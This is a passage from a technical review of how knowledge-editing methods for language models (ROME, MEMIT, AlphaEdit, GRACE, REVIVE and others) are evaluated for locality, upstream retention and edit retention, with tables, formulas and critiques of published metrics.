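| MEMIT | 98% | 13% | 1% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 99% | 37% | 94% | 65% |
| LOKI | 99% | 37% | 96% | 88% |

With fine-tuning, AlphaEdit and LOKI, unrelated answers changed much more slowly than predicted. Rounding can't explain this, because even if AlphaEdit's first score were really 99.5%, the prediction would only be 61%. The most likely reason is that some answers change much more easily than others. Almost any edit may change an answer that the model only narrowly favored, while an answer it gives with confidence stays the same after hundreds of edits.

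MEMIT drifted faster than predicted, which suggests that each edit did more damage than the one before. ROME matched the prediction at 100 edits by coincidence, since its agreement after 10 edits was 41%, while the same calculation gives 66%. All five editors scored between 95% and 99% after one edit, so a user could not have predicted from those scores which would leave 88% of the answers unchanged after 1,000 edits and which would leave none.

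A drifting reference can also harm the editing itself. Song and colleagues' editor selects the parameters it may change by measuring how far each has moved from a reference copy. When they used the parameters from the previous edit as the reference, agreement on questions about images was lower than with the original parameters. They attribute this to the reference gradually moving away from what the model first learned.

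### Near neighbours and random questions

Locality scores also depend on which questions count as unrelated. Eskandar and colleagues give a typical example from zsRE, where the edit is about the date of Air France Flight 447 and the unrelated question is where the seventh game of the World Series is played. CounterFact instead uses questions about near neighbours of the edited subject, such as Kobe Bryant's sport after an edit to Michael Jordan's.

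Near neighbours should be the harder test, but the two datasets' usual scores are not comparable. Xu and colleagues scored both by agreement, after single edits to 50 facts from each dataset. (With a single edit, the previous model is the original, so it doesn't matter which reference they used.)

| Model and editor | zsRE, random questions | CounterFact, near neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 96.6% | 96.0% |
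| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 96.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 96.9% | 95.0% |

Only ROME on Llama 3 shows a clear gap, and the smaller differences mean little with 50 facts. Testing near neighbours helps detect an edit that also changes answers about other subjects with the same relation. But not every editor causes that kind of damage, and a good score on near neighbours doesn't rule out other kinds.

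In models that take images, testing locality with only text questions can miss damage entirely. Song and colleagues report that, for a fine-tuning baseline on MiniGPT-4, agreement on text-only questions was 100% after 1, 100 and 1,000 edits. On questions about images, agreement was 82% after one edit and 51% after both 100 and 1,000. The method presumably changed only the parts of the model that process images, in which case more text questions would not have revealed the damage.

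### Abilities far from the edits

Random questions and near neighbours both resemble the edits. Kwon and colleagues object that a test drawn from the same distribution as the edits cannot detect the collapse of abilities outside that distribution, such as mathematics or programming. They cite several studies in which editing caused such a collapse. In one, a single round of editing changed less than 1% of the first Llama model's parameters and brought its accuracy on other kinds of task close to zero. In others, sequential MEMIT edits reduced mathematical problem-solving performance to zero. In models specialized in programming, editing lowered the share of code with valid syntax by up to 86 percentage points.

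Kwon and colleagues measured both locality and an ability distant from the edits. MEMIT and AlphaEdit use sample text, normally from Wikipedia, to estimate what an edit should leave unchanged. Kwon and colleagues replaced it with text that the model had generated itself, which contains more code and mathematics. The table shows the results for Qwen3 8B after 5,000 sequential CounterFact edits. The unedited model scored 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

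| Editor | Sample text | Locality on near neighbours | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | Wikipedia | 57.3% | 0.2% |
| AlphaEdit | The model's own | 36.9% | 56.5% |
| MEMIT | Wikipedia | 28.8% | 74.1% |

The two scores rank the three models in opposite order, so choosing by locality would mean picking the only one that can no longer do the mathematics at all. GSM8K's strict marking of the final number may exaggerate the loss, since a model could reason correctly but give its answer in the wrong format. But the same model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell from 73.0% to 40.2%, so the damage went beyond formatting.

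A low locality score also doesn't reliably indicate that editing has damaged a model's other abilities. After the same 5,000 edits by AlphaEdit with Wikipedia text, another model, OLMo 2, had a locality of 60.5%, close to Qwen3's 57.3%, but its GSM8K score fell only from 77.3% to 73.9%.

High locality doesn't establish upstream retention, which has to be tested separately on upstream data. If 99% of answers match the original model's, accuracy on those questions can have fallen by at most one percentage point. But nearly all locality questions are short questions about facts rather than a random sample of upstream data, so this limit doesn't extend to mathematics, programming or long pieces of writing, where losses could be larger.

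Answer length may add to the problem. The answer to a locality question is often a few tokens long, while the solution to a mathematical problem can run to a hundred or more, and one wrong token early on can spoil the rest. If an edit gave each token an independent 1% chance of an error that ruins the answer, a two-token answer would avoid such an error 98% of the time, and a hundred-token solution only 37%.

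## Upstream retention: how much of the original knowledge remains

Upstream retention is the edited model's performance on the kind of data it first learned from. Researchers have defined at least five scores for it. Two have almost the same name, but on the same answers one can be 36% and the other 0.90.

### Five scores from the same answers

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On Continual Model Refinement in Out-of-Distribution Data Streams*, trained a question-answering model on one dataset and then corrected its errors on a stream of questions drawn increasingly from other datasets. Their Upstream Knowledge Retention is the accuracy of the current model $f_t$ on the original data $D$:

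$$\mathrm{UKR}(t) = \mathrm{Acc}(f_t, D)$$

To save time, they test only a sample of $D$, and only at intervals.

*Aging with GRACE* uses a Test Retention Rate, the average score of the edited model $f$ on the $N$ examples of its original test set:

$$\mathrm{TRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

where $m$ is the usual score for the task, such as accuracy for a classifier. Despite the name, the formula doesn't include the unedited model, so the result means little without the starting score.

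Huang and colleagues build the starting score in. Their Test Retain Rate divides the number of test questions that the final model $f_T$ answers correctly by the number that the unedited model $f_0$ answered correctly:

$$\mathrm{TestR} = \frac{\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\mathrm{test}}} \mathbb{I}\big(f_T(x)=y\big)}{\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\mathrm{test}}} \mathbb{I}\big(f_0(x)=y\big)}$$

Their Training Retain Rate is the same ratio for a sample of 10,000 training examples.

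The fifth score, the Exact Match Drop Ratio, comes from Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?* Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to the reference answer, and the ratio is its relative change on upstream data:

$$\frac{\mathrm{EM}_{f_T} - \mathrm{EM}_{f_0}}{\mathrm{EM}_{f_0}}$$

As written, the formula for the drop ratio gives a negative number when the model gets worse, but the paper's tables show losses as positive numbers. With the sign reversed, the drop ratio is 1 minus the retain rate on the same questions.

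Suppose an experimenter tests a model on 100 questions from its training data and 100 from its test set. In each set, editing the model turns eight right answers wrong and four wrong answers right.

| | Training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right before editing | 80 | 40 |
| Right after editing | 76 | 36 |
| Upstream Knowledge Retention | 76% | – |
| Test Retention Rate | – | 36% |
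| Training or Test Retain Rate | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Exact Match Drop Ratio (loss as positive) | 5% | 10% |
| Net change in accuracy | −4 points | −4 points |
| Right answers lost, as a share of all questions | 8% | 8% |
| Right answers lost, as a share of those right before | 10% | 20% |

The gap between 76% and 36% comes entirely from before the editing. The same problem affects real comparisons. After edits with GRACE, a classifier of US Supreme Court documents scored 0.81 and a small question-answering model 0.69. But the classifier had started at 0.99 and the question-answering model at 0.72, so the one with the higher score had lost much more. (The 0.99 comes from the paper's table of test data. Its text gives the same figure for the training data, so the true loss may be smaller.)

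Ratios adjust for the starting score, but they make a small loss look larger when that score is low. Huang and colleagues' question-answering model started at 56.6% on training data and 23.1% on test data. A retain rate of 0.95 would mean a loss of 2.8 percentage points on the training data but only 1.2 on the test data.

A retain rate can also exceed 1. If $a_0$ is the accuracy before editing and $g - l$ the net change (answers gained minus answers lost, as shares of the total), then

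$$\text{retain rate} = 1 + \frac{g - l}{a_0}$$

The Test Retain Rate is above 1 whenever the model gains more right answers than it loses, even if it loses many. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a fact-checking model with a penalty on changing its outputs for stored examples, the rate was 1.011, which means that accuracy rose from 76.9% to about 77.7%. The edits corrected real mistakes on the same task as the test, so they probably served as a little extra training.

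In an edit stream, the score also depends on when it is measured. Lin and colleagues report both the average over the stream and the final value. A model whose accuracy at five checkpoints is 80%, 74%, 68%, 62% and 56% would have the same 68% average as one that stays at 80% for four checkpoints and then collapses to 20%, so the average alone would not reveal the collapse.

### Lost answers and new ones

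All five scores depend only on how many answers are right, so they cannot show how many previously correct answers the model now gets wrong. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) object that such scores treat facts as interchangeable, when remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They compare the model's answers to each question before and after post-training, and separately count changes from right to wrong, which they call forgetting, and from wrong to right, which they call backward transfer.

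The same net change can come from many combinations of losses and gains. If accuracy is $a_0$ before editing and $a_1$ after, the share of answers lost, $l$, can be anywhere in the range

$$\max(0,\; a_0 - a_1) \;\le\; l \;\le\; \min(a_0,\; 1 - a_1)$$

A model that scores 50% both before and after editing may therefore have kept every right answer or lost all of them.

Researchers also divide the losses by different totals. Harmon and colleagues' formula divides by the total number of questions, which gives 8% forgetting in both columns of the example. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) divides by the number of questions the model originally got right, which gives 10% and 20%. The second measure is closer to what most people mean by the share of knowledge lost.

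Jin and Ren also track individual answers. In one example, after they corrected a model's answer to a question about public relations research, the model no longer classified "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" as duplicates. Across their single-correction experiments, the model forgot 1% to 10% of upstream examples. Yet for the FLAN-T5 models, the average drop ratio after a single correction by ordinary fine-tuning was between 0.03% and 0.15%. If the two sets of figures describe the same runs, answers that happened to become right offset nearly all the losses.

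Some of the changes are luck. On a multiple-choice test, a model can guess right before editing and wrong afterwards without having forgotten anything. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among $k$ options, and they subtract

$$F_{\mathrm{chance}} = \frac{1 - a_0}{k - 1}\,(1 - a_1)$$

The first factor is the share of questions the model got right by guessing, and the second is its error rate afterwards. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and the model gains no new right answers. The formula attributes 2 points of the loss to luck, leaving 8. (The paper's own worked example arrives at about 6, which doesn't match its formula.)

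The correction is probably too small because it uses the 30% error rate, which includes questions the model can answer. On questions it still can't answer, guesses would be wrong 75% of the time. At that error rate, chance would account for 5 of the 10 points.

Scoring can also miss a correct answer and so count retained knowledge as forgotten. Harmon and colleagues found that models specialized in programming sometimes answered a question about a US president and then continued with code, which made the answer difficult to extract. They studied large-scale further training, but the same could happen after editing, particularly in models that no longer stop after answering.

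### Substitutes for the training data

Lin et al. and Huang et al. trained their models themselves, so they knew the upstream data. This is rarely possible for a general language model. *Aging with GRACE* notes that training data is often proprietary or prohibitively large, so researchers have to test retention on other data.

One substitute is a set of held-out questions from a task the model can already do. For its question-answering model, *Aging with GRACE* uses 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, a standard dataset. This works well for a model that does only one task, but it doesn't measure a general model's other abilities.

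Another is perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts ordinary text. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1$ to $w_n$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 10 tokens, so lower is better. *Aging with GRACE* measures the perplexity of GPT-2 XL on sentences from OpenWebText, a public version of the model's training data. The unedited model's perplexity was 15.98. After 1,392 edits, it was 15.84 with GRACE and 30.28 with ROME. Perplexity covers all kinds of text and needs no questions or answers. But it averages over every token, and most tokens are not facts, so a model could forget many facts with little effect on the average.

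The most common substitutes for a direct measure of upstream retention are benchmarks such as GSM8K and MMLU, which test abilities that users care about. But a benchmark covers only a tiny part of what a model knows, and it can't detect losses in a model that could never do the task. GPT-2 XL scores 21% on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark where guessing would give 25%, so an unchanged score after editing doesn't show that the model kept its original knowledge.

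These substitutes can give conflicting results. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5 7B with several editors. One was LoRA with cautious settings, which fine-tunes a small number of added parameters. The last column of the table shows accuracy on questions about facts Anand had not edited. With each question, the model received a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one.

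| Editor | Perplexity | MMLU | Questions with competing documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.80 | 62.75% | 59.2% |
| LoRA, cautious settings | 28.96 | 62.75% | 47.1% |
| MEMIT | 11.49 | 60.50% | 45.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 30.70 | 27.50% | 2.9% |

Perplexity is nearly the same for LoRA and AlphaEdit, but LoRA left the MMLU score intact while AlphaEdit reduced it to about the level of guessing. The MMLU score, however, doesn't reflect the damage that LoRA did to the model's use of documents. When Anand added enough random noise to the unedited model's parameters to cut MMLU to 37.25%, the noise harmed the model's judgement of evidence less than LoRA had, so LoRA's damage isn't just a side effect of general degradation.

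The identical MMLU scores before and after the edits are limited evidence of retention, because the model may have answered different questions correctly each time. Every MMLU score in the paper is a multiple of 0.25%, which suggests a sample of 400 questions, of which the model would have answered 251 correctly both times.

### From dozens of edits to thousands

In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) carried out an early systematic study of general abilities after editing. They made CounterFact edits one at a time and ran standard benchmarks at intervals. The table shows MMLU scores for Llama 2 7B, which scored 45.9% before editing. PMET is another locate-then-edit method.

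| Editor | 20 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits | 500 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 44.2% | 27.0% | 0.1% | – | – |
| MEMIT | 45.8% | 45.7% | 44.3% | 0% | 0% |
| PMET | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.6% | 45.7% |
| MEND | 45.8% | 45.9% | 45.8% | 45.8% | 45.7% |

A model that knew nothing could still score about 25% by guessing, so forgetting alone cannot explain a score near zero. These models had stopped giving usable answers. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that asks for a program's total downloads over three months. The correct answer is 366. After 50 ROME edits, the model reasoned in fluent sentences but answered 9. After 100, it wrote "4." over and over. After 10,000 sequential edits, the models they tested gave empty or random output to any input, which Li and colleagues call the muting effect.

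They conclude that most editors are safe for only a few dozen edits. PMET and MEND look like exceptions on Llama 2, but PMET reduced Mistral 7B's score to zero after only 20 edits. MEND's MMLU scores may have held steady because its edits barely changed the model's behavior. The study doesn't report how many of these edits worked, and Huang and colleagues had found that MEND's edits soon stop taking effect when made one after another.

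Two of the study's other conclusions fit its own data poorly. The first is that editing affects all abilities about equally, but after 100 MEMIT edits, Llama 2 had lost 3% of its MMLU score and 32% of its GSM8K score, which fell from 14.4% to 9.9%. The second is that larger models suffer less, but 10 ROME edits left the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model at 25.5% on MMLU and the 12-billion-parameter one at 2.6%. All the Pythia models scored close to chance before editing, so they were also a poor choice for measuring lost knowledge.

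Newer editors can make many more edits before the model's performance drops. Many later papers test this on GLUE, a collection of short language tasks such as deciding whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two sentences mean the same thing. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that StableEdit, UltraEdit and RLEdit each kept GLUE scores largely stable through 30,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. In *HiEdit* (2026), scores for most baseline editors declined sharply after 5,000 edits to the same model, while the paper's own editor kept scores close to the unedited model's on most tasks after 10,000.

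*Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) reports a similar contrast on MMLU. With its editor, GEdit, a Llama model's score fell from 62% to 58% over 10,000 edits, while other editors reduced it to 10% within the first few thousand. The test used only 200 questions, so the four-point decline is about eight answers and could partly be noise, but the fall to 10% is far too large to be explained that way.

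Longer edits can cause collapse much sooner. *ManiEdit* (2026) edits passages of text instead of single facts. After 100 such edits with either of two existing editors, AnyEdit and RECT, Qwen2.5 7B scored close to zero on three GLUE tasks. After 500 edits with the paper's own editor, scores were within about a point of the originals, and one rose from 93.8% to 94.2%. Like most of these papers, it reports only net scores, so the model may have lost more correct answers than the change in score suggests.

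*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that RECT lasted until about 3,000 factual edits on Llama 3. The next table compares the number of edits after which different studies found that a model had collapsed. The true number may be lower, because the experimenters tested only at intervals.

| Editor | Model | Edits | Collapsed by | Study |
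|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECT | Qwen2.5 7B | Passages of text | 100 | *ManiEdit* |
| RECT | Llama 3 8B | Facts, 100 per batch | 3,000 | Zhang and colleagues |
| MEMIT | Llama 2 7B | Facts, one at a time | 500 | Li and colleagues |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | Facts, 100 per batch | 1,000 | Anand |
| MEMIT | Llama 3 8B | Facts, 100 per batch | 3,000 | Zhang and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit | Qwen2.5 7B | Facts | 1,000 | Anand |
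| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | Facts, 100 per batch | 8,000 | Zhang and colleagues |

*MetaKE* (2026) supports the later figure for AlphaEdit on Llama 3, finding it still fairly stable after 3,000 edits in batches of 100. The earlier collapse that Anand reported could be due to the model or to the setup, which used 20,000 text samples instead of the usual 100,000 to estimate what to protect. The same number of edits may therefore be safe with one model and setup but destructive with another.

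In Anand's experiments too, edit success did not reflect the loss of original knowledge. Three of the five combinations of model and editor fell to chance on MMLU, but edit success stayed at 100% and locality on neighbouring facts looked normal.

### Damage to the dominant directions

Zhang and colleagues explain the collapse through singular value decomposition, which writes a parameter matrix $W$ as a sum of simple mappings:

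$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each term takes the part of the input along the direction $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along $u_i$. The dominant terms, those with the largest singular values, have the strongest effect.

Their argument has three steps, all tested on Llama 3. First, they rebuilt the model's MLP matrices using only the terms with the largest singular values. The top terms that made up 5% of the sum of all singular values recovered about 62.6% of the original performance on GLUE tasks. Some of that may be guessing, since most of these tasks have only two possible answers.

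Second, they made random changes of equal overall size to different groups of terms. Performance fell sharply when the changes affected the dominant directions but barely fell when they affected the weakest ones.

Third, they made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds of 100 and tracked how the matrices changed. Performance was stable at first, deteriorated rapidly after round 10 and had almost completely collapsed by round 20. Over the same period, the dominant directions gradually rotated until they were nearly at right angles to the original ones. However, the similarity between the dominant parts of the original and edited matrices dropped sharply only after about round 15, when performance was already falling. This step therefore shows that the two kinds of damage occur together, but not that one causes the other.

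Stronger evidence comes from intervening. Zhang and colleagues built a filter called REVIVE that works with existing editors. When an editor proposes a change $\Delta W$, REVIVE first splits it into components along the matrix's own directions:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = u_i^{\top}\, \Delta W\, v_j$$

It then finds the smallest number $k$ of dominant terms whose singular values add up to a chosen share of the total, normally 10%. Finally, it removes every component that takes input from a dominant direction or sends output to one:

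$$\Delta W_{\mathrm{safe}} = \sum_{i>k}\sum_{j>k} \alpha_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}$$

After 10,000 CounterFact edits, editors with the REVIVE filter kept an average of 86.34% of the model's original performance on GLUE. Without it, GLUE performance collapsed under MEMIT, RECT and AlphaEdit. REVIVE also raised MEMIT's edit success after 10,000 zsRE edits from 0.08% to 83.45%.

It is still unclear whether the direction of the changes matters or only their size. In GPT-J, 10,000 MEMIT edits increased one measure of a matrix's overall size from 106 to 20,947. With REVIVE, it rose only to 163, so REVIVE might work mainly by keeping the matrix from growing. Shrinking MEMIT's changes to the size of REVIVE's without filtering their directions could separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include this experiment.

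Two other results suggest that the damage depends more on the direction of the changes than on their size. The random changes in the second step were all the same size, but those along dominant directions did much more damage. PRUNE, an editor that limits the size of the changes but not their direction, had 0% edit success after 10,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3, compared with 56.6% when Zhang and colleagues added REVIVE.

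Protecting more of the matrix leaves less room for new facts. When Zhang and colleagues raised the protected share from 5% to 30% for MEMIT on Llama 3, the score for neighbouring subjects on CounterFact rose from 59.7% to 71.9%. But the share of rewordings for which the model preferred the new answer fell from 86.0% to 67.6%.

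## Edit retention: whether earlier edits survive later ones

Later edits can undo earlier ones as well as damage what the model learned in training. *Aging with GRACE* measures this loss with an Edit Retention Rate, the average score of the final model $f_T$ on all $T$ edits in the stream:

$$\mathrm{ERR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} m\big(f_T(x_i), y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is an edited input, $y_i$ its target answer and $m$ the usual score for the task. If $m$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, this is the end-of-stream success that Huang and colleagues measured.

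The number of edits depends on the editor, because both papers edit the model only when it gets a question wrong, and an editor that spoils later answers creates more mistakes to correct. Huang and colleagues ran one long stream of questions on which the unedited model makes 2,766 mistakes. Transformer-Patcher needed 2,308 edits to get through it, while SERA, an added-memory method, needed 3,558, though both retained 97% of their edits.

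Lin and colleagues use a broader measure, Online Knowledge Retention. It is the accuracy of the current model $f_t$ on all earlier questions in the stream, $Q_{<t}$, including those the model answered correctly without an edit:

$$\mathrm{OKR}(t) = \mathrm{Acc}(f_t, Q_{<t})$$

Suppose a stream has 100 questions, of which the model gets 60 right and needs edits for the other 40. At the end, it still answers 55 of the 60 correctly, and 20 of the 40 edits hold. Edit retention is then 50% and Online Knowledge Retention is 75%. A model that had kept all 40 edits, or only 15 of them, could also score 75%. Online Knowledge Retention estimates how often the model would be right if users asked the old questions again, but it can't show whether the corrections lasted.

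### When a later edit replaces an earlier one

Suppose one edit changes Michael Jordan's sport to baseball and a later one changes it to soccer. The final model should answer "soccer". If the experimenter counts both edits, a model that answers "soccer" has retained one of two, and so has a model that ignored the second edit and still answers "baseball". The count should therefore leave out every edit that a later one has replaced. If $A_T$ is the set of edits still in force at the end,

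$$\text{edit retention} = \frac{1}{|A_T|}\sum_{i \in A_T} \mathbb{I}\big(f_T(x_i) = y_i\big)$$

It is easy to miss that a later edit replaces an earlier one when the two are worded differently. *Knowledge Decoupling via Orthogonal Projection for Lifelong Editing of Large Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates forgetting with two consecutive zsRE edits. The first gives "Swan River" as the body of water by Smith Mountain Dam, and the second gives "Smith River" for a reworded version of the question. Other editors then produce "Smithan River" for the original wording, while the paper's own editor still produces "Swan River", which the paper presents as correct. "Smithan River" is wrong, but "Swan River" is also wrong because the second edit should carry over to the original wording, so what looks like retention is a failure to generalise.

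Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, removed duplicates from zsRE's test set before editing, which left 743 examples. This should remove repeated questions, but reworded questions with contradictory answers could remain if duplicates were matched by exact wording. After they used AlphaEdit to make all 743 edits to Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, retention was 88% with teacher forcing but only 54% when the model generated its own answers.

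### A matrix of repeated tests

*ForgetBench* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retests all the edits made so far after every $k$ edits. This shows when the model lost an edit, which a score taken only at the end does not. It records the results in a matrix $\mathcal{Z}$, where $\mathcal{Z}[t,i]$ is 1 if the model answers the $i$-th edited question correctly in the $t$-th round of tests, and 0 if not.

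A stream of six edits, with a round of tests after every two, might look like this:

| | Edit 1 | Edit 2 | Edit 3 | Edit 4 | Edit 5 | Edit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, after 2 edits | 1 | 1 | | | | |
| Round 2, after 4 edits | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| Round 3, after 6 edits | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Edit success uses only the newest edit in each round (2, 4 and 6), and here it is 100%. Retention is the share of older edits that are correct, averaged over the rounds. If there are $R$ rounds and the model gets $c_t$ of the $n_t$ older edits right in round $t$, then

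$$\mathrm{Ret} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{t=1}^{R}\frac{c_t}{n_t} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{1}+\frac{2}{3}+\frac{1}{5}\right) \approx 62\%$$

The final model has kept only one of its five earlier edits. Its retention score is much higher than one in five because the score gives the first round, when there was almost nothing to forget, the same weight as the last.

The forgetting curve groups the same results by age, the number of edits made since:

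$$\mathcal{F}(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{Z}[t,i] \;\big|\; tk - i = \Delta\big]$$

| Later edits | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 100% | 67% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The half-life is the age at which the curve first falls to half its starting value, which here is two edits. Gu and colleagues smooth the curve before measuring it, by averaging over blocks of ten ages. The curve doesn't isolate the effect of age, because old edits appear only in late rounds. If the whole model deteriorates during the stream, the curve slopes down even if old and new edits are affected equally.

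Temporal consistency is the chance that a correct answer is still correct in the next round:

$$\mathrm{TC} = 1 - \frac{N_{\mathrm{forget}}}{N_{\mathrm{acc}}}$$

$N_{\mathrm{acc}}$ counts correct answers that have a later test, and $N_{\mathrm{forget}}$ counts how many of those are wrong at that test. In the example, three of the five correct answers with a later test become wrong (edit 1 after the first round, edits 2 and 4 after the second), which gives a consistency of 0.4.

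### AlphaEdit remembers the wording

Gu and colleagues applied edits in streams of 500 and tested after every ten. They stopped at 500 because most combinations of model and editor had deteriorated badly beyond that point in preliminary runs. One set of questions, the concept test, covers isolated facts about invented people. For example, an edit might change the answer to "How old is Benjamin White?" from 50 to 37. The table shows selected results.

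| Editor | Model | Edit success | Retention | Half-life in edits | Consistency | Rewording penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 0.56 | 0.275 | 39 | 0.868 | −0.053 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.733 | 236 | 0.717 | −0.161 |
| AlphaEdit | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.885 | 452 | 0.792 | −0.559 |
| AlphaEdit | DeepSeek-R1 7B | 1.00 | 0.979 | over 500 | 0.962 | −0.930 |
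| UltraEdit | DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.10 | 0.066 | 95 | 0.870 | −0.043 |
| WISE | DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.10 | 0.030 | 11 | 0.933 | −0.010 |
| MEMIT | DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.12 | 0.034 | 6 | 0.988 | −0.022 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.059 | 5 | 0.986 | −0.042 |

The rewording penalty is accuracy on reworded questions minus accuracy on the originals. With AlphaEdit, DeepSeek-R1 retained nearly 98% of its edits, but its accuracy dropped by 93 percentage points, to about 5%, when the questions were reworded as, for example, "What is Benjamin White's age?" The model had learned to produce a number after one specific string of words, and it kept doing so for 500 edits.

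Gu and colleagues describe a trade-off between retention and generalisation, since editors with low retention lose few points of accuracy when questions are reworded. Much of this pattern arises because those editors have few points to lose. MEMIT on Qwen2.5 answered about 6% of the original questions correctly and lost 4.2 points on rewordings, which is roughly 70% of its correct answers. AlphaEdit on the same model lost roughly 63%. On Llama 3.1, AlphaEdit retained 73% of its edits and lost only about a fifth of its accuracy on rewordings, so high retention doesn't have to come at the expense of generalisation.

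The half-life also has to be read alongside edit success. On Llama 3.1, WISE had a half-life of 82 edits, longer than AlphaEdit's on Llama 3, but its edit success was 2%, or one correct answer in 50 rounds.

### Multiple-choice questions and luck

The other half of ForgetBench, the scenario test, uses multiple-choice questions about a simulated social network. Twenty AI agents interacted for more than 50 rounds, and a language model then wrote questions about small parts of the resulting network, for example which user both followed a certain account and shared a post about space exploration.

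Several editors did much better here. UltraEdit's retention on Llama 3 rose from 0.032 to 0.557, and AlphaEdit's rewording penalty on DeepSeek-R1 shrank from −0.930 to −0.327. Gu and colleagues suggest that the model can reach an edited fact through related people and events. But the format probably explains some of the difference. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 0.25, and WISE's retention on the two Llama models was close to that, at 0.276 and 0.258. The tables omit the unedited models, whose scores would show how much is due to guessing.

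Gu and colleagues also report that accuracy on these questions can rise as edits get older. Their evidence is a Decay score, the average drop in the forgetting curve from one age to the next, which is sometimes negative. In that average, every age except the youngest and the oldest cancels out:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\Delta=0}^{n-1}\big(\mathcal{F}(\Delta)-\mathcal{F}(\Delta+1)\big) = \frac{\mathcal{F}(0)-\mathcal{F}(n)}{n}$$

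In a stream of 500 edits, only one answer has the maximum age of 499, the answer given in the last round to the first edited question. AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5 had an edit success of 0.96. If that one answer was correct, the Decay score is $(0.96-1)/499 \approx -0.00008$, which is the reported value. The same calculation reproduces the other two negative scores, so each apparent rise seems to depend on a single correct answer.

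### Why MEMIT looks consistent

MEMIT has the highest consistency scores in the concept test, 0.986 and 0.988, although it retained only 6% and 3% of its edits on those models. Temporal consistency is calculated from the answers that are already correct, regardless of how many there are, so an editor that learned only one of 500 edits and kept it would score a perfect 1.

Even so, the formula can hardly produce MEMIT's scores. Each edit has at most 50 tests, so an edit that the model eventually loses can contribute at most 49 correct answers before the loss. If the model had lost every edit, MEMIT's consistency could have been at most $1 - 1/49 \approx 0.98$. A higher score would require some edits to last until the end, but MEMIT's accuracy averaged over all ages was only 0.5% on Qwen2.5 and 0.3% on DeepSeek-R1.

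The scores make more sense if an answer that is wrong in two successive rounds also counts as consistent. Gu and colleagues attribute MEMIT's high consistency to "static, un-updated prediction states", which suggests the same thing. WISE's result on Llama 3 is also consistent with this reading. About 3.6% of its answers were correct. If the correct answers were a random 3.6% each round, $2 \times 0.036 \times 0.964$, or about 7%, of answers would change between correct and incorrect, giving a consistency of 0.93, close to the reported 0.927.

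Under that rule, a broken model can get the highest consistency score. One of the edited models in ForgetBench answered "How old is Mike Rivera?" with a row of commas, and a model that did this for every question would score 1. Qwen2.5 edited with MEMIT was nearly this broken, since only about 5% of the words it produced were English words, numbers or the letters of answer options.

### Forgetting or failure to learn

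In the six-edit example, the model gets edit 5 wrong at its only test. ForgetBench can't show whether the model forgot such an edit or never learned it, because nine out of ten edits have no test until others have followed. With an immediate test of every edit, retention could be the share of successfully learned edits that still hold:

$$\text{retention of learned edits} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{I}\big(f_i(x_i)=y_i \text{ and } f_T(x_i)=y_i\big)}{\sum_i \mathbb{I}\big(f_i(x_i)=y_i\big)}$$

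where $f_i$ is the model just after edit $i$. An editor that learns everything and loses half, and one that learns half and loses nothing, both have an Edit Retention Rate of 50%. On this measure they score 50% and 100%.

If only the final model is available, an experimenter can compare its oldest edits with its newest. Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, using models that answer questions about images. Their edits teach a model to name things it had failed to recognise, such as the nadaswaram, a wind instrument. They applied up to 250 edits in sequence, in five random orders, so it's unlikely that the early edits were harder by chance.

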